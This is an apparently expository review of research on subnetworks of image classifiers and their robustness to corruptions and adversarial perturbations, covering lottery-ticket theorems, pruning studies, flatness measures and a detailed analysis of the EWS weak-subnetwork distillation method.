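Deleting the residual layers of any one block from a trained 54-block network, while leaving the skip connection in place, made no noticeable difference to its error on CIFAR-10 unless the block also reduced the resolution, in which case the error rose modestly. Deleting any single layer from VGG, an older design without skip connections, reduced accuracy to chance. The residual network's error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted. Deleting ten left only about one path in a thousand, yet the error was around 20%.

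Veit and colleagues compare this smooth decline to an ensemble losing members, but say residual networks are not strict ensembles. In the formula, f₂ is nonlinear and takes the sum y₀ + f₁(y₀) as input, so its output doesn't split into one part for each path. The paths also don't make separate class predictions whose losses could be averaged, so the ceiling on the loss doesn't apply to them.

The experiment shows that subnetworks of an ordinary network need not be weak. Their accuracy depends on which parts are removed, and the experiment never removed a skip connection or part of a layer's channels.

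### When stability carries over

A different argument avoids averaging and compares the full network M with one subnetwork α. Let x be a clean image, x′ a perturbed version of it, and d a distance between two sets of output probabilities. The triangle inequality, applied twice, gives

$$d(M(x'),M(x)) \le d(M(x'),\alpha(x')) + d(\alpha(x'),\alpha(x)) + d(\alpha(x),M(x))$$

The left side measures how far the perturbation moves the full network's output. On the right, the middle term measures how far it moves the subnetwork's output, and the outer terms measure how much the two networks disagree on the perturbed image and on the clean image. The inequality follows from elementary geometry and is not a result from the EWS paper.

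One suitable distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1. If the subnetwork's output moves by 0.1 and the two networks disagree by 0.05 on each image, the full network's output moves by at most 0.2. If they disagree by 0.5 on each image, the bound is 1.1, which is no restriction because the distance can't exceed 1. A subnetwork that gave the same output for every image would be perfectly stable, but that alone wouldn't limit how far the full network's output could move.

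A stable subnetwork therefore guarantees a stable full network only if the two agree on perturbed images as well as clean ones. Swapping M and α in the inequality shows that an unstable subnetwork implies an unstable full network only if the two agree closely enough on both the clean and the perturbed image. Weak subnetworks usually fail this condition on clean images because they misclassify many that the full network gets right.

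Distillation can reduce the disagreement. The KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, but by Pinsker's inequality the distance used above is at most the square root of half the divergence. A divergence of 0.10 allows a distance of at most about 0.22. However, matching outputs on clean images limits only the last term. Agreement on noisy images depends on generalization unless training also compares the networks on perturbed images.

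### Two networks with ten channels

Two equally robust networks can have very different subnetworks. Suppose, for example, that there are two classes and the last layer adds up contributions from ten channels. The total is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the other class's, and the network is right when the margin is positive.

Networks A and B each have ten channels and a margin of 10. In A, each channel adds 1 to the margin. In B, five channels add 4 each and five subtract 2 each. If a perturbation lowers each channel's contribution by at most 0.9, each network's margin falls by at most 9, so both networks stay correct with a margin of at least 1.

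Every seven-channel subnetwork of A has a clean margin of 7 and keeps at least 0.7 under the perturbation. The 120 seven-channel subnetworks of B vary much more:

| Adding channels kept | Subtracting channels kept | Number of subnetworks | Clean margin | Margin after losing 0.9 per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | −2 | −8.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 50 | 4 | −2.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 50 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 9.7 |

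B's worst subnetworks are wrong even on the clean image, and the perturbation makes half of its subnetworks wrong. Judged only by its subnetworks, B would seem far more fragile than A, but the two full networks have equal margins both before and after the perturbation. Training that turned B into A would repair all the weak subnetworks without changing the full network's margin.

In this example, if every subnetwork stays correct under a perturbation, the full network must too. This is because each channel appears in seven-tenths of the subnetworks, so their average margin is always 0.7 times the full network's margin. In a real network, contributions add up this simply only in the last layer, so the guarantee does not extend to removing channels from earlier layers.

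Weak subnetworks could still be a warning sign if channels with large contributions were also more sensitive. Suppose the perturbation instead lowers each channel's contribution by 40% of its absolute value. A loses 4 and keeps a margin of 6. The absolute values of B's contributions sum to 30, so B loses 12 and ends at −2. The large contributions that cancel out in B make both its subnetworks and the full network fragile. Whether trained networks behave more like this or like the first case would have to be tested empirically.

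### Good subnetworks in random networks

Strong lottery ticket theorems show an even larger gap between a network's performance and that of its subnetworks. A strong ticket is a subnetwork of a random network that performs well with its random weights unchanged, whereas an ordinary lottery ticket needs training after pruning.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) considers any target network of depth l whose weights are within certain bounds. It proves that a wide enough random network of depth 2l very probably contains a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's for every input of length at most 1.

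The proof builds each target weight from random ones. If a target weight is 0.37 and the random weights are uniform between −1 and 1, about one in 100 of them will be within 0.01 of it, so a mask can keep one of those and remove the rest. The actual proof uses products of two weights from successive layers, so the random network has to be twice as deep as the target.

Later proofs keep several weights and use their sum. For example, 0.62 and −0.24 add up to 0.38. Twenty random numbers have more than a million subsets, so a few numbers are enough to get close to almost any value needed. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) reports that this approach reduced the required width from the order of d⁵ℓ² to the order of d log(dℓ) for a target of width d and depth ℓ. For a target of width 100 and depth 10, that is a reduction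 from a trillion to about 700, ignoring constants.

Experiments also support the idea. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) cites earlier work in which a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights contained a subnetwork as accurate on ImageNet as a trained ResNet-34.

The theorem is about approximation, but it also has a consequence for robustness. Suppose the sign of the target's output gives the class, and that output stays at least 0.5 away from zero for every permitted change to an image. A subnetwork whose output is within 0.1 of the target's on all those inputs stays at least 0.4 away from zero on the same side, so it withstands the same changes. The full network is random and untrained, so on average it performs at chance, yet it can contain this robust subnetwork. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) reports finding such subnetworks in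 experiments.

The theorem by Kumar and colleagues goes further. It shows that one random network very probably contains approximations of every target in the class they consider simultaneously. If that class includes both a robust classifier and one that gets every image wrong, the same random network contains approximations of both. If masks can remove any weights, the accuracy of the best or worst subnetwork may therefore show only that the network is large.

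These theorems are about random networks and masks that remove individual weights, so they don't describe the width-0.7 subnetworks of a trained ResNet. Removing whole units is more restrictive than removing individual weights. Malach and colleagues show that, in random networks with one hidden layer, it is only as powerful as training the last layer on fixed random features, which cannot efficiently approximate even a single standard unit. But *Polynomially Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale, 2023) proves that many large random convolutional networks contain good subnetworks under structured pruning, which removes whole groups of weights.

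Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best weight mask for every dataset. With two classes, the least accurate subnetwork is the most accurate one when the labels are reversed, so finding the weakest subnetwork is unlikely to be easier. A search like the one in EWS can find weak subnetworks, but they may not be the weakest.

### Masking as a change to the weights

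Subnetworks are connected to research on flat minima because masking a network changes its weights. A trained network is near a minimum of its training loss, and the minimum is flat if the loss rises only a little when the weights change. Removing weights with a mask m is the same as adding ν = −(1 − m) ⊙ θ to the weights θ, so a network with strong subnetworks is flat in these directions.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Their average-case measure is

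$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta;\,\theta+\nu)\right]-\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta;\,\theta)$$

where δ is a permitted change to the image and ν is a random change to the weights. It is the average rise in the loss on attacked images, with a new attack for each changed network. Replacing ν with random masks would turn it into the average loss of the subnetworks under attack minus that of the full network.

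Across their networks, flatness and the loss on attacked test images had a correlation of 0.85. Testing the across-network claim requires this kind of comparison, but with masks instead of the random weight changes used here. The table shows some of their results. A lower flatness value means a flatter minimum, and robust error is the share of images misclassified under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Flatness value | Robust error (%) | Robust error with early stopping (%) |
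|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 54.3 | 53.6 |
| Entropy-SGD (favours flat minima) | 0.28 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| MiSH (a different activation function) | 1.56 | 59.8 | 53.7 |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 61.2 | 54.0 |
| Standard adversarial training | 1.21 | 62.8 | 54.6 |

The correlation between flatness and robustness has clear exceptions. Entropy-SGD has the flattest minimum in the table but only the third-lowest robust error, and MiSH has a sharper minimum than standard adversarial training but a lower robust error. Overfitting could explain much of the correlation. Stopping training before the network overfits improved both flatness and robustness and removed most of the differences in robust error between several methods.

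Adversarial weight perturbation is closer to a causal test, because it trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights. Compared with standard adversarial training, it lowered the robust error by 8.5 points without early stopping but by only 1.0 point with early stopping.

Masks also change the weights much more than some of the changes in the study did. If the weights in a layer have similar sizes, removing a share r of them is a change of relative size √r. At width 0.7, a mask removes about 51% of the weights between two layers, which is a relative size of 0.71. The study's random changes had a relative size of up to 0.5, and its worst-case changes, chosen to do as much damage as possible, were limited to 0.00075. Removing even one channel from a layer of 512 has a relative size of about 0.044, nearly 60 times the limit on the worst-case changes.

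Masking and random noise also change the weights in different directions. A mask sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, while random noise changes all of them slightly, so a network could tolerate one and not the other.

The results also give little support for concentrating on the weakest subnetworks. The correlation with robustness was only 0.54 for worst-case changes, although Stutz and colleagues note that the worst-case measure depends more on the chosen size limit and is harder to compare across methods.

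They also say that the flatness of the loss on clean images cannot be expected to track adversarial robustness. That counts against using subnetworks' accuracy on clean images to predict how well the full network will withstand an attack.

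## Pruning experiments: sparse subnetworks that keep, lose or exceed the network's robustness

The strong lottery ticket theorems show that a fragile network can contain a robust subnetwork, at least when the network is wide and random. Pruning experiments test networks of ordinary size, and their results seem to conflict. Some pruned networks are almost as accurate as a full network on clean images but much less accurate on noisy ones, while others are more accurate than a full network on the same kinds of corruption.

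The results conflict partly because researchers prune networks differently and make different comparisons. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten, while a dense network keeps them all. Some studies compare the sparse network with its parent, the dense network it was pruned from. Others compare it with a separate dense network of the same architecture. Only a comparison with the parent gives direct evidence on whether a subnetwork's robustness predicts that of the network containing it.

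### Noise and the loss of robustness

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-50 networks while training them on ImageNet. Their method, gradual magnitude pruning, repeatedly sets the smallest weights to zero until the network reaches a chosen sparsity. Removed weights still receive updates, so they can return if they grow large enough. The team trained several networks from scratch at each sparsity and averaged the results. The table gives clean accuracy and averages calculated from the team's figures for 12 types of corruption.

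| Test images | Dense (%) | 70% sparsity (%) | 90% sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Three types of noise | 43.8 | 39.9 | 29.7 |
| Nine other corruptions (blur, fog, contrast and so on) | 52.9 | 50.8 | 47.8 |

At 90% sparsity, clean accuracy is 4.1 points lower than in the dense networks. Accuracy on noise is about 14 points lower, and accuracy on the nine other corruptions is 5.1 points lower. Pruning therefore widens the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy by about 10 points for noise but by only 1 point for the other corruptions, where most of the loss could reflect the lower clean accuracy.

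Accuracy drops most on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixel values with extreme ones. It falls from 42.2% for the dense networks to 25.3%, a loss of 17 percentage points, or 40% of the dense networks' accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues also looked for clean images on which pruning changes the most common prediction. At 90% sparsity, these made up about 10% of the ImageNet test images, and the dense network classified only 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 participants, such images were more likely than others to show several objects (59% against 40%) or to require a choice between very similar classes (44% against 9%). But they were no more likely to look blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted (14% in both groups), so a network's errors on them may not show how it will handle noise.

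Each sparse network had its own random initialization, so it is not a subnetwork of any dense network in the comparison. The results show that training sparse networks this way makes them more sensitive to noise, but not whether a subnetwork is more or less robust than its parent.

### Comparing pruned networks with their parents

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) compared each pruned network with the network it came from. They trained a full network, removed its least important weights or filters, retrained the rest on the original schedule, and repeated the pruning and retraining to reach higher sparsities.

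Their main measure is the prune potential, the highest sparsity at which the pruned network's error is at most half a percentage point above its parent's. Suppose a parent misclassifies 20% of foggy images, and its pruned versions misclassify 20.2% at 50% sparsity, 20.4% at 70% and 22% at 90%. The prune potential for fog is then 70%. The table compares the prune potential on clean images with the average on corrupted ones.

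| Network and dataset | Weights, clean (%) | Weights, corrupted (%) | Filters, clean (%) | Filters, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| Wide ResNet-16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |

VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet can both lose 98% of their weights with almost no effect on their accuracy on clean images. On corrupted images, the Wide ResNet can still lose 95.7%, but VGG-16 only 80.9%. Because this difference doesn't appear on clean images, it is a problem for any plan to use subnetworks' clean accuracy as a diagnostic. However, these percentages, called the prune potential, compare each pruned network only with its own parent, so they don't show which parent is more robust.

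Noise was again the hardest case, with ResNet-20's prune potential falling to almost zero on Gaussian, impulse and shot noise. A potential of zero means that even light pruning lowers accuracy by more than half a point, which can still be a small loss. Liebenwein and colleagues also found that pruning ResNet-20 widened its robustness gap, by up to a little over 2 points when they removed weights and 3 points when they removed filters. They used corruptions of medium severity, so the losses might be larger on more heavily corrupted images.

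They also checked whether pruned networks still behave like their parents. On images with random noise, a pruned ResNet-20's predictions matched its parent's more often than a separately trained full network's did. In a second test, they hid all but the 10% of pixels in each image that mattered most to the parent's prediction. Pruned networks could still classify these images confidently, but the separately trained network could not. The similarity weakened as they removed more weights, and at 98% sparsity it no longer appeared in the pixel test.

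These tests come close to checking whether a subnetwork resembles its own full network more than an unrelated network does, which the experiment by Guo and colleagues did not check. Retrained sparse subnetworks do, but it is less clear whether weak subnetworks do, since they have lost much more accuracy. A pruned network can also resemble its full network on most images and still lose more accuracy to noise than the full network does.

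Training on some corruptions reduced the problem. Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the experiments with nine types of corruption in both training and retraining, then tested on the remaining types. The pruned networks recovered much of their prune potential, although it stayed low or varied widely between runs for some corruptions. The training and test corruptions came from the same four families (noise, blur, weather and digital), so the results are limited evidence about unfamiliar kinds of corruption.

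### Sparse networks that beat dense ones

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that earlier studies had found losses because they used unsuitable pruning methods. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10 with five architectures and sparsities from 50% to 95%:

- Fine-tuning prunes a trained network once, then trains the remaining weights for 40 more epochs, or passes through the training images.
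- Gradual magnitude pruning is the method that Hooker and colleagues used.
- Weight rewinding is a version of Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket method. Each round of training removes 20% of the remaining weights and returns the others to their values from early in training.
- Learning rate rewinding does the same but keeps the trained weights. It restarts only the learning rate schedule, which controls how large the updates are.
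- Edge-popup searches for a good mask in a random network and never trains the weights.
- Biprop also searches a random network, and reduces its weights to binary values.

Fine-tuning and gradual pruning made networks less accurate than dense ones on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity. The other four methods usually made them more accurate than dense ones. The table shows results for ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, with ordinary training and with AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each image.

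| Method | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Clean, AugMix (%) | Corrupted, AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95.1 | 73.7 | 95.5 | 89.2 |
| Learning rate rewinding | 95.6 | 76.1 | 96.3 | 89.8 |
| Weight rewinding | 95.2 | 74.3 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| Edge-popup | 94.1 | 76.0 | 94.4 | 87.9 |
| Biprop | 93.6 | 74.6 | 93.7 | 87.1 |

With ordinary training, learning rate rewinding adds 2.4 points on corrupted images but only 0.5 on clean ones, so it narrows the robustness gap. Edge-popup gains nearly as much on corrupted images, despite losing a point on clean ones. But AugMix adds more than 15 points to the dense network, and most of the benefit of pruning then disappears. With AugMix, learning rate rewinding is only 0.6 points ahead of the dense network, and edge-popup is 1.3 points behind it. Sparsity and augmentation may provide some of the same benefit.

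The methods ranked similarly on a test that went beyond the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Diffenderfer and colleagues added wave patterns of a single frequency to the test images, from broad bands to fine stripes, and measured the error at each frequency. In an eight-layer network at 80% sparsity, edge-popup and biprop lowered the error across nearly the whole range, by up to 50 points. The two rewinding methods brought smaller improvements, while fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised the error by as much as 10 points at some frequencies.

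The rewinding methods also train for much longer than the dense network. The dense ResNet-18 trained for 160 epochs. Reaching 90% sparsity takes ten rounds of pruning, and each round adds about 148 epochs, for a total of about 1,640. Some of the gain might therefore come from the repeated training rather than removing weights.

Diffenderfer and colleagues partly tested this at 95% sparsity by changing fine-tuning into learning rate rewinding one step at a time. Pruning once and fine-tuning for longer gave 70.9% accuracy on corrupted images. Restarting the learning rate schedule raised this to 72.6%, and spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%. The dense network scored 73.7%, so networks with the same architecture and sparsity can be more or less robust than the dense one, depending on how they became sparse. However, even four rounds take about 750 epochs,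 so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of gradual pruning from that of extra training. A dense network trained for the same number of epochs, with the same restarts, would be a better baseline.

The pruning method alone can't explain the conflict between studies either. Liebenwein and colleagues used a procedure close to learning rate rewinding and still found losses. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that the parent network has to be large enough. This fits the results for ResNet-20, which has roughly a fortieth of the weights of their ResNet-18, and for the Wide ResNet, which lost almost no prune potential. It fits VGG-16 less well, because that network is also large and its prune potential still fell by 17 points.

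Some sparse networks have no dense parent. Dynamic sparse training starts with a sparse network and changes its connections during training, typically by removing the smallest weights and adding new connections elsewhere. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) reports that three such methods can consistently beat dense training on corrupted images and videos, particularly at sparsities between 10% and 50%. Diffenderfer and colleagues found gains even at 95% sparsity, so better corruption robustness does not require light pruning. Because the dynamically trained networks were not cut from a dense one, their results are evidence for the training method but not for a link between a subnetwork's robustness and its parent's.

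### Letting attacked images choose the weights

Adversarial robustness raises a further problem, because the smallest weights are not necessarily the least useful ones under attack. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, therefore let the attacks determine which weights to remove. With θ as the trained weights and m as a mask that keeps at most k of them, their search tries to solve

$$\min_{m}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta;\,m\odot\theta)\right]$$

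where δ is a permitted change to the image. This is the same objective as in adversarial training, except that the search changes the mask and leaves the weights alone.

A mask contains only zeros and ones, so gradient descent can't adjust it in small steps. HYDRA instead gives every weight an importance score, which can take any value, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
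2. Give each weight in layer i a starting score proportional to the weight itself:

$$s_i^{(0)}=\sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}_i}}\cdot\frac{\theta_i}{\max|\theta_i|}$$

Here fan-in is the number of inputs to each unit in the layer.

3. Run attacked training images through the network, using only the k weights whose scores are largest in absolute value.
4. Update all the scores to lower the loss, including those of weights that the mask currently removes. The search acts as if the mask varied smoothly with the scores, so a removed weight can return if including it would help.
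5. After 20 epochs, fix the mask and fine-tune the remaining weights on attacked images for another 100 epochs.

Suppose a layer has four weights, 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, and the mask keeps two. Without the constant, the starting scores are 1, −0.63, 0.38 and −0.13, so the first mask keeps 0.8 and −0.5, just as magnitude pruning would. If the search changes the scores to 0.9, −0.2, 0.6 and −0.1, the mask keeps 0.8 and 0.3 instead, even though the weights haven't changed.

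The full VGG-16 had a robust accuracy of 51.9% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with the 8/255 bound. The table shows robust accuracy after pruning and fine-tuning.

| Method | 90% sparsity (%) | 95% sparsity (%) | 99% sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |
| Removing the smallest weights | 47.7 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| Training a small network from scratch | 45.6 | 42.3 | 24.6 |

HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning grows from 1.8 points at 90% sparsity to 7.6 at 99%. The starting scores matter a good deal, since random ones gave a robust accuracy of about 45% at 90% sparsity, no better than training a small network from scratch. Sehwag and colleagues also tried much longer PGD attacks and a combination of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, and the pruned networks followed the same trend as the full ones.

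The sparse networks are usually less robust than the networks they were pruned from. On ImageNet, the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 32.0% to 21.4% at 95% sparsity and 13.0% at 99%. The main exception was a Wide ResNet trained on SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, whose robust accuracy rose from 60.1% to 62.8% at 90% sparsity.

Removing whole filters reduced robustness far more than removing individual weights. When Sehwag and colleagues pruned half the filters of the VGG-16, robust accuracy fell from 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and 34.7% with magnitude pruning. Halving the filters in every layer removes about three-quarters of the weights between layers, but HYDRA lost only 2.4 points when it removed 90% of the weights individually. The subnetworks in EWS also lack whole channels, so results from pruning individual weights probably overestimate their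 robustness.

How well the parent network was trained can also affect whether a pruned network appears more robust than its parent. The figures in the table come from a strong form of adversarial training that uses extra unlabelled images. With that training, pruning VGG-16 to 90% sparsity with HYDRA appears to lower robust accuracy by 2.4 points. With the older method of Mądry and colleagues, the same pruning appears to raise it by 0.9 points, from 44.2% to 45.1%. The training method changes HYDRA's score at that sparsity by 4.4 points, while HYDRA's lead over a rival method, Adv-ADMM, is only 0.7 points.

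Published figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) address this with a common benchmark in *Adversarial Pruning*. They classify methods by when they prune and how they choose what to remove, then re-evaluate the methods under the same conditions. The benchmark can show which pruning method works best, but it compares networks that the methods have optimized for robustness, so it can't show how an ordinary subnetwork's robustness relates to its parent's.

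Hooker, Liebenwein, Diffenderfer and Sehwag, each with colleagues, pruned only convolutional networks. Their numbers may not hold for transformers, which many recent image models use, because transformers mix information between parts of an image differently.

### Robust subnetworks of untrained networks

Searching for a mask can produce robustness even when the weights are random. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* uses a search much like HYDRA's but skips training the weights before and after the search. In its main experiments, all the weights in a layer start with the same size and differ only in sign, so the search can't favour large weights.

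On CIFAR-10, a subnetwork with 20% of the weights of a random ResNet-18 came within 2.1 points of the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18, and within 2.4 points of its clean accuracy. The ImageNet experiments compared subnetworks of larger random networks with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 of similar size:

| Network | Weights kept | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
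|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-18 | 100% | 11.2 | 56.3 | 37.1 |
| Subnetwork of random ResNet-50 | 40% | 9.4 | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| Subnetwork of random ResNet-101 | 25% | 10.6 | 60.6 | 40.7 |

The bound here is 2/255. At 4/255 the ResNet-101 subnetwork's lead in robust accuracy shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.2. All these figures come from PGD, and AutoAttack might give lower ones.

The ResNet-101 subnetwork beats the ResNet-50 one, probably because the larger parent gives the search more weights to choose from. The search does worse when it keeps more than about 60% of the weights, because the subnetwork becomes similar to the full random network, whose accuracy is close to chance.

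The search used attacked training images to choose the mask, so this robustness comes at least partly from the search, although the paper describes it as "inborn". Removing rows or small blocks within filters gave weaker results than removing single weights, and the search found no subnetworks with decent robustness when it was limited to removing whole channels.

### One parent with very different subnetworks

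In one experiment, Sehwag and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 in different ways, then searched each for a subnetwork with half its weights. They did not fine-tune the subnetworks, so each differed from its parent network only in the weights the mask removed.

| How the parent was trained | Parent's robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy of the subnetwork found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On clean images | 0 | 43.5 |
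| On attacked images | 51.9 | 51.4 |

The parents differ by 51.9 points, but their subnetworks differ by only 7.9. The first subnetwork's 43.5% gives no reason to suspect that its parent fails on every attacked image.

Sehwag and colleagues also searched the adversarially trained parent for clean accuracy instead of robust accuracy. They found a subnetwork that classified 94.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 82.7% for the parent and 95.0% for a network trained on clean images. This subnetwork may well have lost much of its parent's robustness, since there is usually a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

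A subnetwork's robustness is little evidence of its parent's robustness, because choosing a mask is itself a kind of training. Masking a large network means deciding which of its millions of weights to keep, and attacked images guide all of those decisions. Fine-tuning adds even more information that the parent never had. The parent matters somewhat, since the search found a better subnetwork in the adversarially trained network, but most of the first subnetwork's robustness must come from the mask.

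The experiment still doesn't show whether typical subnetworks reflect their parent's robustness. A search finds an unusually good subnetwork, and even a very fragile network might have one. Random masks, like those Guo and colleagues drew, avoid this problem because they aren't selected for robustness, whereas the pruning studies all selected which weights to keep.

Subnetworks of the same network can have different weaknesses. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* reports that adversarial images made for one subnetwork of a random network often fail against another subnetwork of a different sparsity. The paper uses this in a defence that switches between subnetworks at random, so that an attacker doesn't know which one will classify the image.

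## The training experiment: finding weak subnetworks and distilling into them

EWS tries to make the full network more robust by strengthening its weak subnetworks. It changes the weights themselves, whereas the pruning studies changed which weights a network keeps. Training alternates between two tasks. First, a small second network, the controller, learns to propose subnetworks with low accuracy. Then the classifier learns from the labels as usual, while one of the proposed subnetworks learns to match the full classifier's output.

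Guo and colleagues published two versions of the method with different settings. Their formulas omit some details that affect how training changes the full network.

### How the controller builds a subnetwork

The controller is an LSTM, a recurrent network that makes a series of choices and stores information about the earlier ones. It always starts from the same state and receives no image as input, so it can only learn which subnetworks are weak in general, not which ones fail on a particular image.

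The controller works through the classifier block by block. It first chooses which paths to keep, then which channels to keep in each layer on those paths. Guo and colleagues took this design from neural architecture search, where researchers usually train a controller to propose accurate networks.

For each choice, the controller gives every option a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The controller then draws as many options as the width allows, without replacement. Suppose a layer has four channels with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the width allows two of them. If the first draw is channel 1, the other three probabilities add up to only 0.6, so the controller scales them up to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The chance of drawing channel 1 and then channel 3 is 0.4 × 0.33, or about 0.13. The reverse order has a chance of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10,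 so the controller selects this pair about 23% of the time.

The controller's next choice should depend on what it has already kept, so the LSTM's next input is the average of the chosen options' embeddings. Each embedding is a list of 100 numbers that represents one option. If embeddings had only two numbers, keeping two channels with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 2) would give an input of (0.5, 1). Averaging keeps the input the same length however many channels the controller keeps.

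A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks with three layers on each residual path, so a complete proposal takes at most 64 rounds of choices, 16 for paths and 48 for channels. A single round can be large, though, because the widest layers have 2,048 channels and a width of 0.7 keeps about 1,434 of them.

### Learning to find low accuracy

If ψ stands for the controller's weights and π for the probabilities with which it draws subnetworks, the aim of the search is

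$$\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim\pi_\psi}\left[R(\alpha)\right]$$

where R(α) is the accuracy of subnetwork α. Keeping or removing a channel is an all-or-nothing choice, as with HYDRA's masks, so the controller uses a policy gradient, which needs only the accuracy of the subnetworks drawn and the probability of drawing them. For each update, the controller draws eight subnetworks, measures their accuracy on a batch of training images, and computes

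$$g=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}R(\alpha_i)\,\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(\alpha_i)$$

On average, g points in the direction that raises the expected accuracy. To find weak subnetworks, the controller has to move the opposite way, from ψ to ψ − ηg, where η is the step size.

For example, suppose there are only two possible subnetworks, A with an accuracy of 60% and B with 20%. The controller has one score for each, and both scores start at 0, so each subnetwork has a probability of 0.5. The eight draws happen to give four of each. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to A's score is 0.5 for every draw of A and −0.5 for every draw of B, so the entry of g for A's score is

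$$\frac{4\times0.5\times0.6-4\times0.5\times0.2}{8}=0.1$$

The entry for B's score is −0.1. With a step size of 1, A's score falls to −0.1 and B's rises to 0.1. The probability of drawing B rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and the expected accuracy falls from 40% to 38%.

The update rule printed in the revised version has a plus sign where this one has a minus. In the example, the printed rule would cut B's probability to 0.45 and raise the expected accuracy to 42%, so the controller would learn to find strong subnetworks and EWS would train the best ones. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since it contradicts the stated aim and is the correct sign for architecture search, where the aim is high accuracy. The main paper doesn't report the accuracy of the subnetworks that the controller proposes, which would have shown which way the search went. Anyone reproducing EWS should therefore check the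 sign in the code that Guo and colleagues released.

Even with the right sign, an update based on eight subnetworks is noisy. Accuracy is never negative, so each draw pushes down the probability of whichever subnetwork came up, including the weak one. If the draws gave two of A and six of B, g would be zero and the controller would not change. With one of A and seven of B, it would move towards A, the stronger subnetwork. The printed rule omits the usual remedy, which is to subtract a baseline, such as the average accuracy, from each R(α). With a baseline of 40%, every split of the eight draws would give the same entry, 0.1. A real search is also much harder than this example, because a single accuracy figure is the feedback for thousands of separate decisions about channels.

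The search could also succeed but find subnetworks that aren't very useful to train. At a width of 0.5, the controller keeps one of the two paths in every residual block, and it could keep the skip connection each time. That subnetwork would have very few layers left and an accuracy close to chance. Distilling into it would directly train only those layers, which contain a minority of the network's weights. The stated objective also has no term that rewards variety, so the controller could repeatedly select the same few subnetworks.

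### Alternating between search and training

Training a weak subnetwork makes the controller's knowledge out of date. If distillation raised B's accuracy from 20% to 65%, A would become the weaker of the two, but a controller trained on the old figures would still favour B. The classifier's ordinary training changes the accuracies as well. EWS therefore keeps training the controller alongside the classifier. In the revised version, each training step goes as follows:

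1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. On every tenth step, draw eight subnetworks, measure their accuracy on this batch and update the controller.
3. Draw one subnetwork from the controller.
4. Run the full network and the subnetwork on the batch, and compute the loss.
5. Update the classifier's weights.

The loss in the fourth step has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(M(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha(x),M(x))$$

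M(x) and α(x) are the output probabilities of the full network and the subnetwork. CE is the cross-entropy, which here is the log loss for the correct label y. The weight λ is normally 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

The subnetwork never learns from the labels directly. Guo and colleagues considered training it on them too, but found that matching the full network worked best. In the distillation that Hinton and colleagues described, the teacher finishes training before the student starts, but in EWS the full network starts with random weights, so at first its outputs carry almost no useful information for the subnetwork to copy.

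### A teacher that changes with its student

How training the student changes the teacher, through the weights they share, depends on two details.

Distillation code commonly stops the gradient of the KL term from passing through the teacher's output, which makes that output a fixed target for the step. Here the teacher is the full network, and the paper's update rule includes no such block. It differentiates the whole KL term with respect to the shared weights. Read literally, the rule moves the subnetwork and the full network towards each other.

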